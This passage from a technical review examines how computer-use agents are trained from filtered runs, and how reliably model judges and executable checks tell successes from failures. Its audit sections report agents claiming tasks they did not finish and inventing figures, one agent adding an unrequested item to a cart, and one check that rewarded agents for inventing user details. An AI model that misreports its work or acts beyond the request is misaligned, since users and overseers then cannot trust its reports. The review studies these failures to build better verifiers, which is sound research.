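The projects also differ in their tasks, other training data and probably computing budgets, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of how they used failures. UI-Voyager offers the fairer comparison because all three of its methods started from the same model, and training on fork points scored about five points higher than reinforcement learning. However, Lin and colleagues tested plain GRPO and PPO, without a sampler like SCALECUA's. Models seem to learn more from a fixed set of phone tasks when trained on fork points, while reinforcement learning has reached higher scores on desktop tasks when developers could supply thousands of tasks at the right difficulty.

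The approaches also work together. In UI-Voyager, one round of imitating successful runs brought the model to 64%, a level that GRPO and PPO needed about 175 training steps to reach from the untrained model. Xue and colleagues expect online reinforcement learning to be the next stage for EvoCUA.

### Restoring an earlier screen

To record a recovery, developers have to return the software to its state after the mistake. Bu and colleagues reset the machine and replay every action up to that point. They switch off automatic updates and notifications, and discard runs in which the replayed screens no longer match the original ones. Xue and colleagues similarly restore failed runs to collect examples for EvoCUA's initial training, and also reject inconsistent states. They note that identical actions can lead to different screens because of delays or small changes in how a page is drawn.

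StepFun's researchers avoid replay by having the student start each task afresh, but this takes many more steps in the live software. They suggest saving intermediate states instead, as CUA-Master does with its snapshots. None of these methods works well on a real website, where developers can't undo a sent message or restore a sold-out item. EvoCUA's preference pairs and UI-Voyager's corrections avoid this problem by using only stored runs, but nobody tests whether the corrected action would have made the failed run succeed.

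### Finding the true cause

The first step where a failed run differs from a successful one isn't always a mistake. Suppose the successful agent sorts by price, while the failed one types a price limit and later misclicks. Both methods are sensible, but a preference pair at that first difference would teach the student to avoid typing a price limit and leave the misclick uncorrected.

*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) defines the critical error more strictly, as the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success, assuming the rest of the run then went correctly. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to general language-model agents, creating a preference pair only after an alternative action has changed the outcome from failure to success. Even this check can mislead if developers try each alternative only once. If the agent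 has a 30% chance of finishing the task from a given screen whichever action it takes, an arbitrary alternative will appear to fix the failure 30% of the time.

An agent may also not notice a mistake right away. If it forgets to sort by price, it may see nothing wrong until it compares the basket with the instruction. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) therefore distinguishes the step where an error becomes visible from the earlier step the agent should return to. EvoCUA's second preference pair relies on the problem already being visible on the next screen, which is true of the repair kit mistake but not of the forgotten sort.

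Some failures have no single cause. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) finds that many failures come from long stretches in which the agent keeps acting without making progress. Correcting the first wrong step would prevent that particular stall, but the student also needs to learn how to get out of a stall. Recovery data that starts at several depths, or UI-Voyager's repeated corrections, suits these failures better than a single correction pair.

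### Needing at least one success

Most of these methods need a successful run to show what the agent should have done. UI-Voyager needs one among the student's own attempts. Gu and colleagues discard any group in which every attempt failed, and StepFun's method drops tasks that the student can't complete even with a guide. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of only failures either, because every score is zero. For a task that the student solves 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains both a success and a failure only 34% of the time.

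The main argument for using failures is that they show what the student can't yet do, but these methods are least able to use the tasks it never solves. EvoCUA can partly address this by taking a successful run from an equivalent task or having another model write the better response, though neither guarantees that the correction is right.

Lv and colleagues make the tasks easier instead. Their system looks for the earliest step at which a failed run strayed from the goal, then divides the task into smaller ones, each with its own starting state and checking program. It also combines solved tasks into harder ones. Adding both kinds of task raised their student model's score from 64.6% to 68.7%. When the same error recurs across many tasks, BlueLM-GUI's developers also generate new practice tasks for that weakness, because repairing individual runs doesn't remove it.

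## Can automatic judges tell a success from a failure?

Correcting a failed run usually requires a successful one for comparison, and a verifier decides which runs count as successful. Suppose the agent in the tent shop puts the repair kit in the basket but reports that it added the tent. If the verifier accepts the report, an outcome filter keeps the run and the student learns the mistake. A fork-point method can do more damage, because if another run clicked the right tent but failed later for a different reason, the method may teach the student to choose the repair kit over the tent.

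Step filters often rely on verdicts too. WebSTAR's developers graded steps only in runs that GPT-4o had judged successful. In online reinforcement learning, one wrong verdict can have a large effect. If all eight attempts at a task fail and the verifier accepts one of them, GRPO gives every action in that run a score of +2.65, which is higher than the +1.73 in the earlier example with two real successes. Developers can do without verdicts only if they train on every run in the same way.

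### Three sources of verdicts

The easiest verdict to obtain is the agent's own report at the end of the run, which is the only one ProCUA-SFT provides. Another model can instead judge the run from its record, including the instruction, the actions and some of the screenshots. Such a judge can assess almost any task on any website, but the screen doesn't always show whether the agent succeeded. For example, *CUARewardBench* includes a task to compress an image to under 600 KB, and none of the agent's screenshots showed the size of the finished file.

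The third option is an executable check, a program that inspects the final state of the software. In the tent shop, it would look up the basket in the shop's database. Each task needs its own check, and the developers need access to the state, which they rarely have on a live website. Some verifiers combine the approaches. *VeriCUA* (2026), for example, tests one that examines the machine after the run, so its evidence isn't limited to what the agent displayed.

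### How errors build up in the training data

Two rates describe a judge's errors. The *false positive rate*, $f$, is the share of failed runs that it accepts. Its *recall*, $r$, is the share of successful runs that it accepts. Developers who filter runs care most about purity, the share of true successes among the runs they keep, which most audits call precision. If a share $b$ of all attempts succeed, then

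$$\text{purity} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}.$$

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports false positive rates of at least 45% for WebVoyager's judge and at least 22% for WebJudge, Online-Mind2Web's judge. The rate for the paper's own judge, the Universal Verifier, was close to zero. The table shows the resulting purity, assuming a 2% false positive rate for the Universal Verifier and 85% recall for every judge.

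| False positive rate | Purity if half the runs succeed | Purity if one run in ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 65% | 17% |
| 22% | 79% | 30% |
| 2% | 98% | 83% |

If the teacher solves a task one time in ten, 100 attempts yield about ten successes and 90 failures. A judge with a 22% false positive rate keeps about 20 of those failures, along with 8.5 of the successes on average. On easy tasks, the runs it keeps include a much smaller share of failures because there are fewer for it to accept. Hard tasks, where the student most needs good examples, therefore end up with the highest share of failures in their training data.

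Repeated attempts at a task make it more likely that the judge will accept a failure. Developers who use a strict filter may have the teacher try a hard task 32 times to get one success. If the teacher can't solve the task, a judge with a 2% false positive rate has a 48% chance of accepting at least one of the 32 failures, assuming its errors are independent. But a judge probably repeats the same mistake on a given task, so some tasks the teacher can't solve would contribute many false successes and others none.

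### What audits of model judges found

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 runs by four models on five sets of web tasks. Six experts labelled the runs for success, side effects and repetition. The paper then tested 12 model judges against these labels. A judge based on GPT-4o had the highest purity, 69.8%, with a recall of 83.1%.

People labelled about 27% of the full collection as successes. If the same share holds for the runs in the test, the judge accepted only about 14% of the failures (its false positive rate), even though 30% of the runs it accepted were failures. Purity was low because failures outnumbered successes by almost three to one. Purity figures from different audits aren't directly comparable, because this ratio can differ between them.

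Many of the judge's errors came from trusting the agent. In one case, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column, and the agent opened the second product in the first row. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it had found the right one, and the judge repeated this. In another case, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the basket, but the judge described a completed purchase.

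Judges had improved considerably by mid-2026. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 new runs from websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows. Three people labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled the disagreements. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 89.7%. It accepted 91% of the successes and 11% of the failures. GPT-4o, the best judge in the earlier audit, accepted 31% of the failures here.

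An 11% false positive rate is still high for difficult tasks, where few runs succeed. With Claude Opus 4.8's two rates, 89% of the accepted runs would be real successes if half of all runs succeeded, but only 48% would be if one in ten did. Sun and colleagues also selected 284 runs that were hard to judge, mostly ones the human labellers had disagreed on. On these, the same model accepted 30% of the failures and was no more accurate overall than a judge that rejected every run.

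In two-thirds of their errors, the judges accepted an unfinished task. Sun and colleagues attribute this to judges relying more on the agent's account than on the screen. When they removed the text of the agent's thoughts and actions, accuracy fell by 7.2 points and 22.7% of the verdicts changed. Showing the judge a different selection of screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point. Removing only the thoughts lowered accuracy by just 1.8 points, so most of the useful text was the list of actions, which is real evidence of what happened. The experiment shows that judges make little use of the screenshots, but it is weaker evidence that the agent's commentary misleads them.

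Two smaller audits report good agreement on desktop tasks. *WindowsWorld* (2026) compared a model judge with two human annotators on 100 tasks and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 for the final verdicts. This measure corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The judge's false positives arose mainly when an action looked successful in the history but another window hid the actual result.

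Wei and colleagues checked the verifier in their ANCHOR pipeline by sampling 100 runs after verification. People judged the runs without seeing the verifier's verdicts and agreed with it on 87, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 79.0% to 92.2%. If the sample contained only accepted runs, as the description suggests, 87% is the estimated share of accepted runs that were successes, and we can't tell from the sample how many good runs the verifier rejected.

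ANCHOR also makes successes more common by changing the task. If the agent chooses font size 19 when the instruction specified 20, a model can change the instruction to 19. This turns a failure into a valid example of a slightly different task. By the purity formula, a higher share of successes among all runs raises the purity of the kept runs, even if the verifier is no more accurate.

### How the Universal Verifier works

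Rosset and colleagues designed the Universal Verifier around the ways that simpler judges fail. It makes many separate model calls, in this order:

1. A model writes a scoring guide from the task alone, before it sees the run. Early versions wrote the guide and scored the run in one call, and the model tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met.
2. The system rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and selects the best few for each. Evidence from the middle of a long run therefore reaches the judge without every other screenshot alongside it.
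3. The judge scores the run from the agent's text, then scores it again with the selected screenshots. A difference between the two can expose an invented claim. In one run, the agent reported that a model had improved a captioning score by 6.2%, but the page said 2.8%.
4. A separate search looks for lasting changes that the user didn't ask for. When a user wanted to compare delivery times for a car part, one agent also put the part in the shopping cart.
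5. The judge decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The scoring guide should not include criteria beyond what the task requires. For a task about finding a concert and songs by its performers, an early guide also included criteria for ticket prices and web links. A run earned 5 of 9 points and failed. Without those extra criteria, it earned 5 of 6 and passed. Some criteria are conditional. If the user says to buy ordinary blueberries when organic ones are unavailable, the guide counts only the criterion that applies.

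The verifier produces two results. The outcome is a yes-or-no verdict on whether the user got what they wanted. The process score measures how well the agent worked:

$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\text{points earned on the criteria that apply}}{\text{points available on the criteria that apply}}.$$

The process score penalises the agent only for things it could control. A login wall or a sold-out product costs it nothing if it reports the problem. Criteria are also independent, so one mistake doesn't cost points several times over. Suppose an invented guide for the tent shop gives 4 points for choosing the cheapest two-person tent, 3 for putting the chosen tent in the basket and 3 for reporting its name and price:

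| What happened | Process score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent adds the right tent and reports it | 10/10 | Success |
| The right tent is sold out, and the agent says so | 10/10 | Failure |
| The agent adds a dearer tent and reports it accurately | 6/10 | Failure |
| The agent adds two of the right tent | Below 10/10, depending on how serious the extra tent is | Failure |

Finding side effects is difficult. When one of Lù and colleagues' judges, based on GPT-4o mini, reported a side effect, it was right only about 7% of the time. Rosset and colleagues don't give separate error rates for their search for side effects.

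The verifier uses a lot of computing. It made 65 model calls for one run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, although most of those calls can happen at the same time.

### Testing the Universal Verifier

To test the verifier, Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench, a collection of Fara-7B's runs with human labels for process and outcome. In-house experts labelled 140 runs. Outside annotators supplied by the company Browserbase labelled another 106, with two people on each run. The table shows errors on the outcome verdict.

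| Judge | Model | Failures accepted, in-house | Successes rejected, in-house | Failures accepted, outside | Successes rejected, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

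The Universal Verifier accepts far fewer failures than the other judges, but it rejects almost a third of the successes. On tasks where one run in ten succeeds, 88% of the runs it keeps would be real successes if it accepts 1% of failures, as in the in-house figures, but only 49% if it accepts 8%, as in the outside figures. A judge for hard tasks therefore needs a near-zero rate of accepting failures.

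The in-house result is probably too favourable, because the lead author revised the verifier through 32 experiments over three weeks, scoring it against the same in-house labels. The sample is also small, with about 59 failures implied by the reported percentages. Even a judge that accepted none of them could plausibly have an underlying false positive rate of up to 5%.

The outside labels have a different problem, because annotators could revise them after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning. After first judging each run on their own, they changed 34 of their outcome judgements, about one in six, and 31 of those changes were from success to failure. The table uses the final labels. Against the original labels, the verifier's false positive rate was 5%, but it rejected 62% of the runs that annotators had called successes.

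Some of the changes corrected mistakes. One task asked for the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions, and an annotator had passed the run because the agent set the right filters. The verifier's explanation showed that a cheaper car was still visible in the results. But people may also defer to a detailed explanation, and the experiment can't separate that effect from genuine corrections.

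The claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other depends on which labels are used. The verifier's kappa of 0.58 on outcomes is similar to the 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators, but it was measured against labels the annotators gave after seeing the verifier's verdict. Against their original labels, the verifier's kappa was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators. The annotators agreed less with each other on process, with a kappa of 0.45, so a perfect process score may not exist.

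Rosset and colleagues credit the verifier's design for its advantage, because giving the older judges GPT-5.2 made them stricter but only modestly improved their overall agreement with people. Their other tests suggest that the model matters too. When both judges used GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier accepted 36% of the in-house failures, not far below the 45% that WebVoyager's judge accepted, though its kappa was much higher (0.53 compared with 0.31). The design therefore improves agreement with people with both models, but the near-zero false positive rate also depends on using a strong model.

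Fara1.5 filters runs from live websites by the process score, which had false positive rates of 4% on the in-house runs and 20% on the outside ones.

### Successes that the checks reject

Executable checks tend to make the opposite mistake, rejecting runs that succeeded. In Lù and colleagues' audit, the official checks reached 83.8% purity, well above any model judge, but accepted only 55.9% of the successes. Many checks compare the agent's answer with a fixed text. One required exactly "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

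*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs that five tests had recorded as failures. Two models labelled all of them, and two groups of people reviewed 104, including all those on which the models disagreed. The study found that 10.7% of the 150 runs had actually succeeded and another 4.7% involved broken tasks. In one broken task, the agent had to display the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

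Dong and colleagues' 10.7% error rate is a share of rejected runs, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier audit's 44%, which is the share of successes that were rejected. Most runs in the earlier audit were failures, so wrongly rejected successes made up only about 15% of its rejections.

The checks also vary in quality. On OSWorld, 8 of the 57 recorded failures were actually successes. Dong and colleagues found no such errors among 24 runs on WorkArena, where programs inspect the records of a business application. *OpenComputer* (2026) reports that its finished checks matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model judge with the same checklist matched them on 95. Lv and colleagues found that the checks their SCALECUA system generates automatically agreed with experts on 82.5% of 160 runs and on 78.0% of the OSWorld portion.

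When an outcome filter wrongly rejects a successful run, it mostly wastes the money spent on producing that run. The same mistake does more harm when developers use failures as negative examples, because the student then learns to avoid actions that worked. This may have happened in Terminal-World, whose tests apparently rejected many sound runs.

A check can also reject good behaviour consistently. The first verifier for WebTailBench penalised agents for stopping at a customer-details page when the user hadn't provided the details. An agent could pass by inventing a name and address, so filtering with this rule would have favoured runs that did so. Awadallah and colleagues changed the rule so that stopping counts as success in such cases.

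### Combining judges and paying for better ones

A majority vote helps only slightly because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Sun and colleagues found that a vote among the three best judges was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge. In 99% of cases, at least one judge in the whole pool was right, but voting didn't reveal which one.

Requiring unanimous agreement is more useful for filtering, since developers can discard the uncertain runs. *CUARewardBench* tested this on 272 desktop runs, about half of them successful. Its best single judge had 82.9% purity and 77.0% recall. When three judges had to agree, purity rose to 89.8% and recall fell to 56.8%. If error rates stayed the same on tasks with a one-in-ten success rate, requiring unanimity would raise purity from about 34% to 48%, so about half of the kept runs would still be failures.

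Sun and colleagues trained a smaller judge, OS-Shepherd-9B, on data labeled by agreement among strong judges. Training cut the share of failures that the model accepted from 40% to 14%, although it also began to reject more successes. Judging all 1,019 runs cost $1.36 with this model and about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8. At about ten cents per run, Opus is affordable for filtering runs that cost about a dollar each to produce, but reinforcement learning requires many more judgments. Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest training run makes 51,200 calls to the judge, which would cost about $4,000 with Opus and $68 with their model.

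### From better verdicts to better students

A judge's agreement with human labels doesn't show how much a better judge would improve the student, because some false successes can do much more harm than others. A run that picks the second-cheapest tent when asked for the cheapest still teaches the student to search, sort and use the basket, while a run that invents a result teaches it to report work it hasn't done. Two judges with the same false positive rate could therefore produce students of different quality.

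WebSTAR's comparison of two step graders and the Dockerless experiment on coding agents both suggest that a flawed judge can be worth using. When WebSTAR replaced o4-mini with a cheaper grader, the smaller student model's performance fell more than the larger one's, so some students may be more sensitive to a judge's errors than others.

A direct test for whole runs would filter the same pool with judges of different known error rates, then train copies of the same model on equal numbers of the runs each judge accepted. *CUARewardBench* didn't test its unanimous vote in training. It also says the vote may discard the most valuable examples, since the runs on which judges disagree may not be a random sample of the successes.

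## What filtering does to the mix of tasks and actions

Filtering runs by outcome changes the mix of tasks and actions the student trains on, even if the judge makes no mistakes, because the runs that pass aren't a random sample of the teacher's runs. The filter keeps many runs of tasks the teacher usually completes and few runs of tasks it usually fails. Within each task, it keeps only the approaches that worked.

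### How success rates reweight the tasks

Let $w_i$ be task $i$'s share of all attempts and $p_i$ the teacher's success rate on it. With a perfect verifier, the task's share of the kept runs is

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,p_i}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j}.$$

Suppose half the attempts are at easy tasks and succeed 90% of the time, and half are at hard tasks and succeed 10% of the time. Out of 100 attempts, keeping only the successful runs leaves 45 easy ones and 5 hard ones, so easy tasks go from 50% of the data to 90%. If the judge makes mistakes, the hard runs it keeps are also more likely than the easy ones to be failures it wrongly accepted.

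Within a task, the filter leaves the proportions among successful runs unchanged, as *RL's Razor* (2025) states in a lemma. But it reduces the share of any approach that fails more often than average. If the teacher uses two methods equally often, and one works 90% of the time and the other 30%, the second supplies only a quarter of the kept runs.

Developers can reduce the bias towards easy tasks by attempting each task several times and keeping one successful run. With $K$ attempts, a task's share is proportional to $w_i\,[1-(1-p_i)^K]$. For $K=16$, an easy task almost certainly yields a success and a hard one does so 81% of the time, so the split between easy and hard tasks is about 55 to 45.

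*SlimSearcher* (2026), which trains web-search agents, selects questions by difficulty. It attempts each question four times and keeps it only if some attempts succeed and some fail. In the example, where easy tasks succeed 90% of the time and hard ones 10%, this rule keeps 34% of each group because both are equally likely to give mixed results.

| Rule | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every success | 90% | 10% |
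| Keep one success from 16 attempts | 55% | 45% |
| Keep one success from four attempts, if at least one failed | 50% | 50% |

The even split discards about two-thirds of the tasks in both groups. All three rules remove tasks that the teacher never solves. A task it solves 1% of the time has a 15% chance of appearing in the training data after 16 attempts.

These are shares of runs, but the student trains on steps. If an easy run takes 7 steps and a hard one takes 30, the 90-to-10 split in runs becomes about 68 to 32 in steps, so the length of the hard runs offsets some of the bias.

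Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out what these choices mean for a model that trains on its own successes. If it learns from every success equally, training raises the average success rate across tasks. If it averages over the successes on each task first, training raises something close to the average logarithm of the success rate, which rewards progress on hard tasks more. Differentiating their formula for $M$ attempts shows that the second method multiplies the push on a task with success rate $p$ by

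$$\frac{1-(1-p)^M}{p}.$$

With 16 attempts, the factor is 8.1 for a task with a 10% success rate and 1.1 for one with a 90% success rate. It never exceeds $M$, however hard the task. Making more attempts therefore changes the training objective as well as how precisely it is estimated. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about a related method.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm to the plain average, and a sufficiently flexible model trained to the optimum would solve every task under either. A small student with a limited training budget won't reach that optimum, so the choice between the two affects which tasks it learns.

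### What a second round does

When self-training is repeated, the mix of kept runs in the second round depends on where the tasks come from. Suppose the first round raised success rates to 95% on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones, and the developers reuse the original task pool. Easy tasks then make up 83% of the kept runs, down from 90%, because the model improved proportionally more on the hard ones.

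If the developers instead write new tasks that resemble the ones the model solved, 90% of the second pool is easy before filtering. If the success rates stay the same, filtering raises that share to 99%. After $n$ such rounds, a task's share is proportional to $w_i\,p_i^{\,n}$, where $w_i$ is its initial share and $p_i$ is its success rate.

Filtering can also narrow the range of methods used within a task. In software that always responds the same way, filtering a second time changes nothing, since every surviving run already works. Where success depends partly on luck, each round of filtering favours the more reliable method. Suppose two methods start out equally common and work 90% and 60% of the time. If the model reproduces its training data exactly, the first method supplies 60% of the kept runs after one round and 77% after three.

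Filtering can also remove methods by chance. If developers keep one successful run per task at random, a method used in a fifth of the successes on a task will be missing from the data 80% of the time. If they keep four, it will be missing 41% of the time. Keeping one run per task therefore balances the tasks but reduces the variety within each. A model that trains only on its own runs may never rediscover a method it has stopped using.

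### Long runs, recoveries and rare applications

Long tasks offer more chances to fail, so keeping only successful runs reduces their share of the data. If a teacher makes an error on 2% of steps, never recovers from one, and attempts seven-step and fifty-step tasks equally often, the share of fifty-step tasks falls from half to 30% after filtering.

In EvoCUA, Xue and colleagues report that raising the step limit from 15 to 50 improved the 32-billion-parameter model's OSWorld score by about 16 points, but going beyond 50 helped much less. They attribute the smaller gain mainly to a shortage of training runs longer than 50 steps. Most OSWorld tasks need fewer than 50 steps, so the test itself could also explain part of it.

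An outcome filter keeps recoveries that lead to success, but other selection rules often remove them. Fara1.5's efficiency check penalizes detours, and SlimSearcher keeps only the most efficient correct run for each question. Xiaomi's phone agent gets its recoveries from corrected actions for earlier errors. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* describes a single training set that combines these corrections with frequent tasks, unusual requests, and examples of particular skills.

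Runs with unusual combinations of applications are scarce even without a filter. Jung and colleagues profiled about 35,000 of the runs they collected for ProCUA-SFT and found that 74% used a single application. In the full pool of 111,862 runs, only 2,065 used a combination of applications that occurred three times or fewer. A success filter would probably shrink that group further, since tasks that span several applications tend to be harder.

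Jung and colleagues therefore gave the task generator those rare runs as examples and asked for similar tasks. The resulting 353 runs averaged 3.3 applications and 35 actions, compared with 2.0 and 27 in the main training set. Jung and colleagues don't appear to have tested how much these runs help a student model.

### Learning when to stop

Each successful run contains one stopping action, so these actions make up a larger share of the data when runs are shorter. They are 20% of the steps in a five-step run and 2% in a fifty-step run.

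Filtering out failed runs raises the proportion of steps that are stop actions. Suppose 80 runs succeed in 10 steps each, and 20 failed runs continue to a 40-step limit without stopping. The 80 stops are 5% of all 1,600 steps, but 10% of the 800 steps left after filtering. Masking redundant steps raises the proportion further.

Xue and colleagues found that too many examples of successful stopping make a model quit early, and too few make it fail to stop. They call the distribution of stopping actions the most critical variable to control in training. Their model, EvoCUA, quickly learned to declare tasks impossible, but it needed a carefully adjusted number of examples to learn to recognise success.

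Trimming runs on impossible tasks may help explain this difference. The declaration of failure makes up a large part of what remains of those runs, while successful runs keep most of their other steps, so the stop is a much smaller part of each.

Xue and colleagues require the thought before the stopping action to refer to visual evidence that the task is complete, so that the model doesn't simply memorise the action. This depends on the evidence being sound. When a judge accepts an unfinished run, the student gets an example of stopping on the wrong screen. Accepting unfinished work was the most common error in the large audit of judges.

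Xue and colleagues draw this finding from their experience over more than a thousand experiments, but they don't publish the proportion they settled on or the scores for other proportions. Developers of other models have to find their own balance, which probably changes with task length.

### Spending more attempts on harder tasks

EvoCUA's developers use an increasing list of budgets $k_1, k_2, \dots$ and a decreasing list of required success rates $\tau_1, \tau_2, \dots$. If $\text{SR}(k_i)$ is the success rate observed over $k_i$ attempts, the system stops at the first budget that meets its requirement:

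$$K^* = k_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \min\{\,i : \text{SR}(k_i)\ge\tau_i\,\}.$$

In an invented example, the budgets are 4, 16 and 64 attempts, and the required success rates are 75%, 25% and 5%. A task that the model solves 90% of the time usually stops after 4 attempts, with about 3.6 successes. A task it solves 10% of the time usually continues to 64 attempts, with about 6.4 successes. If the developers keep every success, hard tasks supply about 64% of the kept runs, compared with 10% under equal budgets.

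The budget rule can therefore reverse the filter's bias, but Xue and colleagues don't report a score for the rule alone. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to mathematics, allowing 2, then 10, then 100 attempts as the problems get harder.

*Marathoner* (2026) shows how much a filter can remove when developers don't increase the budget. Its teacher, Kimi K3, attempted 53,000 command-line tasks in each of three agent programs. Only about a quarter of the runs in each program, 13,078 to 14,159, passed all their tests. Depending on how many tasks were solved in more than one program, between just over 12,000 and nearly 39,000 tasks contributed nothing. These tasks are presumably harder than average. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about discarded runs on coding problems.

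### Balancing by application

Developers can also change the mix after collecting the runs. Jung and colleagues tested this on the ProCUA pool by selecting runs in four ways and training the same model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, for about 700 steps (parameter updates) each time. To balance by application, they took runs in turn from each combination of applications, such as a browser with a spreadsheet. To balance by action, they grouped runs by the set of actions each contained and took runs in turn from each group.

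| Selection | OSWorld score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 26.3% |
| No balancing | 27.3% |
| By application combination | 30.9% |
| By action set | 24.9% |
| By application combination, then by action set | 25.5% |

Jung and colleagues conclude that covering many combinations of applications matters most. The score was 3.6 points higher with this balancing than with none, a difference of about 13 of OSWorld's 369 tasks. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 3.3 points, so this single comparison is weak evidence.

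The last row also complicates their conclusion, because that selection balanced the applications first and still scored lower than no balancing. Either balancing the actions does enough harm to outweigh the benefit of balancing the applications, or some of the differences are due to chance. Balancing the actions could do harm by making unusual gestures as common in training as ordinary clicks, even though most tasks seldom need those gestures.

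The test also covers only a small part of the training. With the full dataset, the model reached 45.0% after about 4,800 steps. At 700 steps, the unbalanced version had barely passed its starting score, so the best selection at that stage may not be the best for a longer run. ProCUA-SFT also has no outcome filter, so the test measured the effect of balancing a pool that contains both successes and failures. Nobody appears to have repeated it on a pool that a filter had already skewed.

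### The tasks that were never proposed

Some of the bias arises before any run begins. Jung and colleagues use one model, Kimi-K2.5, to both invent and carry out the tasks. They argue that the model therefore doesn't propose goals beyond its ability, so it completes more runs. But this also keeps difficult tasks out of the pool, and later filtering can't add them back.

Wei and colleagues criticise data of this kind for depending too much on the agent's competence. They say that failures cut runs short and bias the data towards easier tasks, and that the generator can propose tasks only for features it has information about. Their ANCHOR pipeline builds new tasks from 168 checked runs. The new tasks branch off at three to five points in each run where the screen shows new options, such as a newly opened panel. The agent reaches an advanced screen by replaying checked steps, so it has to solve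 only the new part itself.

On 214 OSWorld tasks, three student models each scored higher when trained on ANCHOR's data than when trained on ordinary generated tasks. The scores were 20.6% against 17.8%, 7.9% against 5.6%, and 7.0% against 5.1%, or gains of six, five and four tasks. However, the starting runs came from the same test environments, which may have helped. ANCHOR also rewrites some tasks to match what the agent actually did, so the agent's habits still influence the final mix.

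For Fara1.5, Awadallah and colleagues try to control the mix directly. A coverage tracker counts how often each website, complexity level, phrasing style and other feature appears in the task specifications, so the developers can see which are scarce. Because it tracks tasks when they are proposed, the three verifiers can still skew the mix afterwards if complex tasks fail more often. Awadallah and colleagues don't publish the mix after filtering or a comparison without the tracker.

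### The student's own runs or a stronger teacher's

A stronger teacher can solve more of the hard tasks, which would reduce the filter's bias. But its runs may contain actions and reasoning that the student would almost never produce. Xue and colleagues require on-policy data for repeated training, though they give their reason as a hypothesis.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Off-Policy to On-Policy*, tested the two kinds of data on UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Their teacher was Agent S2, a system in which separate models plan, act and locate items on the screen. They converted 115 of its successful runs into the student's format and tried several ways of using them:

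| Training | All OSWorld-Verified tasks | 241 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | 5.7% |
| Imitating the teacher's converted runs | 17.7% | 1.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on the student's own runs | 23.6% | 5.3% |
| Adding the student's re-runs of the teacher's plans | 27.3% | 5.1% |
| Full method | 32.1% | 10.3% |

Imitating the teacher made the student worse, even though every imitated run had succeeded. Training the student only on its own runs hardly changed its score. For the re-runs, GPT-4o summarised each teacher run as a plan, which the student carried out in its own way, succeeding in 76% of the re-runs. The full method stores one successful run per task and uses that run only when all eight of the student's new attempts fail. Whenever the student succeeds by itself, its new run replaces the stored one.

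Wang and colleagues also measured how unfamiliar the runs were to the student. On a small set of tasks, 58% of the text fragments in the teacher's original runs had a probability below 20% under the student model, compared with 32% in the converted runs and 11% in the student's own re-runs. Converting the format therefore removed only part of the mismatch.

Jung and colleagues got the opposite result with the same student. Training on Kimi-K2.5's runs raised the student's OSWorld score from 26.3% to 45.0%. One likely reason is the amount of data, since Wang and colleagues imitated only about 1,070 steps and ProCUA-SFT has 3.1 million examples. The student trained on Kimi's runs scored only 11.7% at the first measurement during training, far below its starting score, and then improved steadily. Training on unfamiliar data may therefore lower an already trained student's score at first and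 raise it only after many more examples.

The teachers also differ. Kimi-K2.5 is a single model that works from screenshots, and its recorded histories have the same layout as the student's input. Awadallah and colleagues chose a single-agent teacher for Fara1.5 partly for this reason. They also banned elaborate web addresses, which likewise adapts the teacher's behaviour to the student without giving up the teacher's greater ability.

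*Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026) shows why a better model's action can make a weaker model fail. In text-based science and shopping tasks, the experiment continued from a state the small student model had reached, once with the student's chosen action and once with the teacher's. The student took all the remaining actions in both cases. Where the two models differed most, using the teacher's action turned failure into success in 8.8% of decisions and success into failure in 10.8%. On balance, the teacher's actions helped on the science tasks but hurt on the shopping tasks. Some actions help only if the model that chose them also carries out the rest of the plan.

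Letting the teacher take over for a few steps can combine student and teacher runs. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), the student starts a task, the teacher continues from a random point, and only the teacher's steps become training targets. On search questions and command-line tasks, students trained on these short continuations beat the best student trained on complete teacher runs. Running the teacher cost an estimated 20% less on the search questions and 83% less on the command-line tasks. The continuations weren't filtered by outcome, so the gain didn't depend on selecting tasks that the teacher could finish. None of the three test environments used screenshots.

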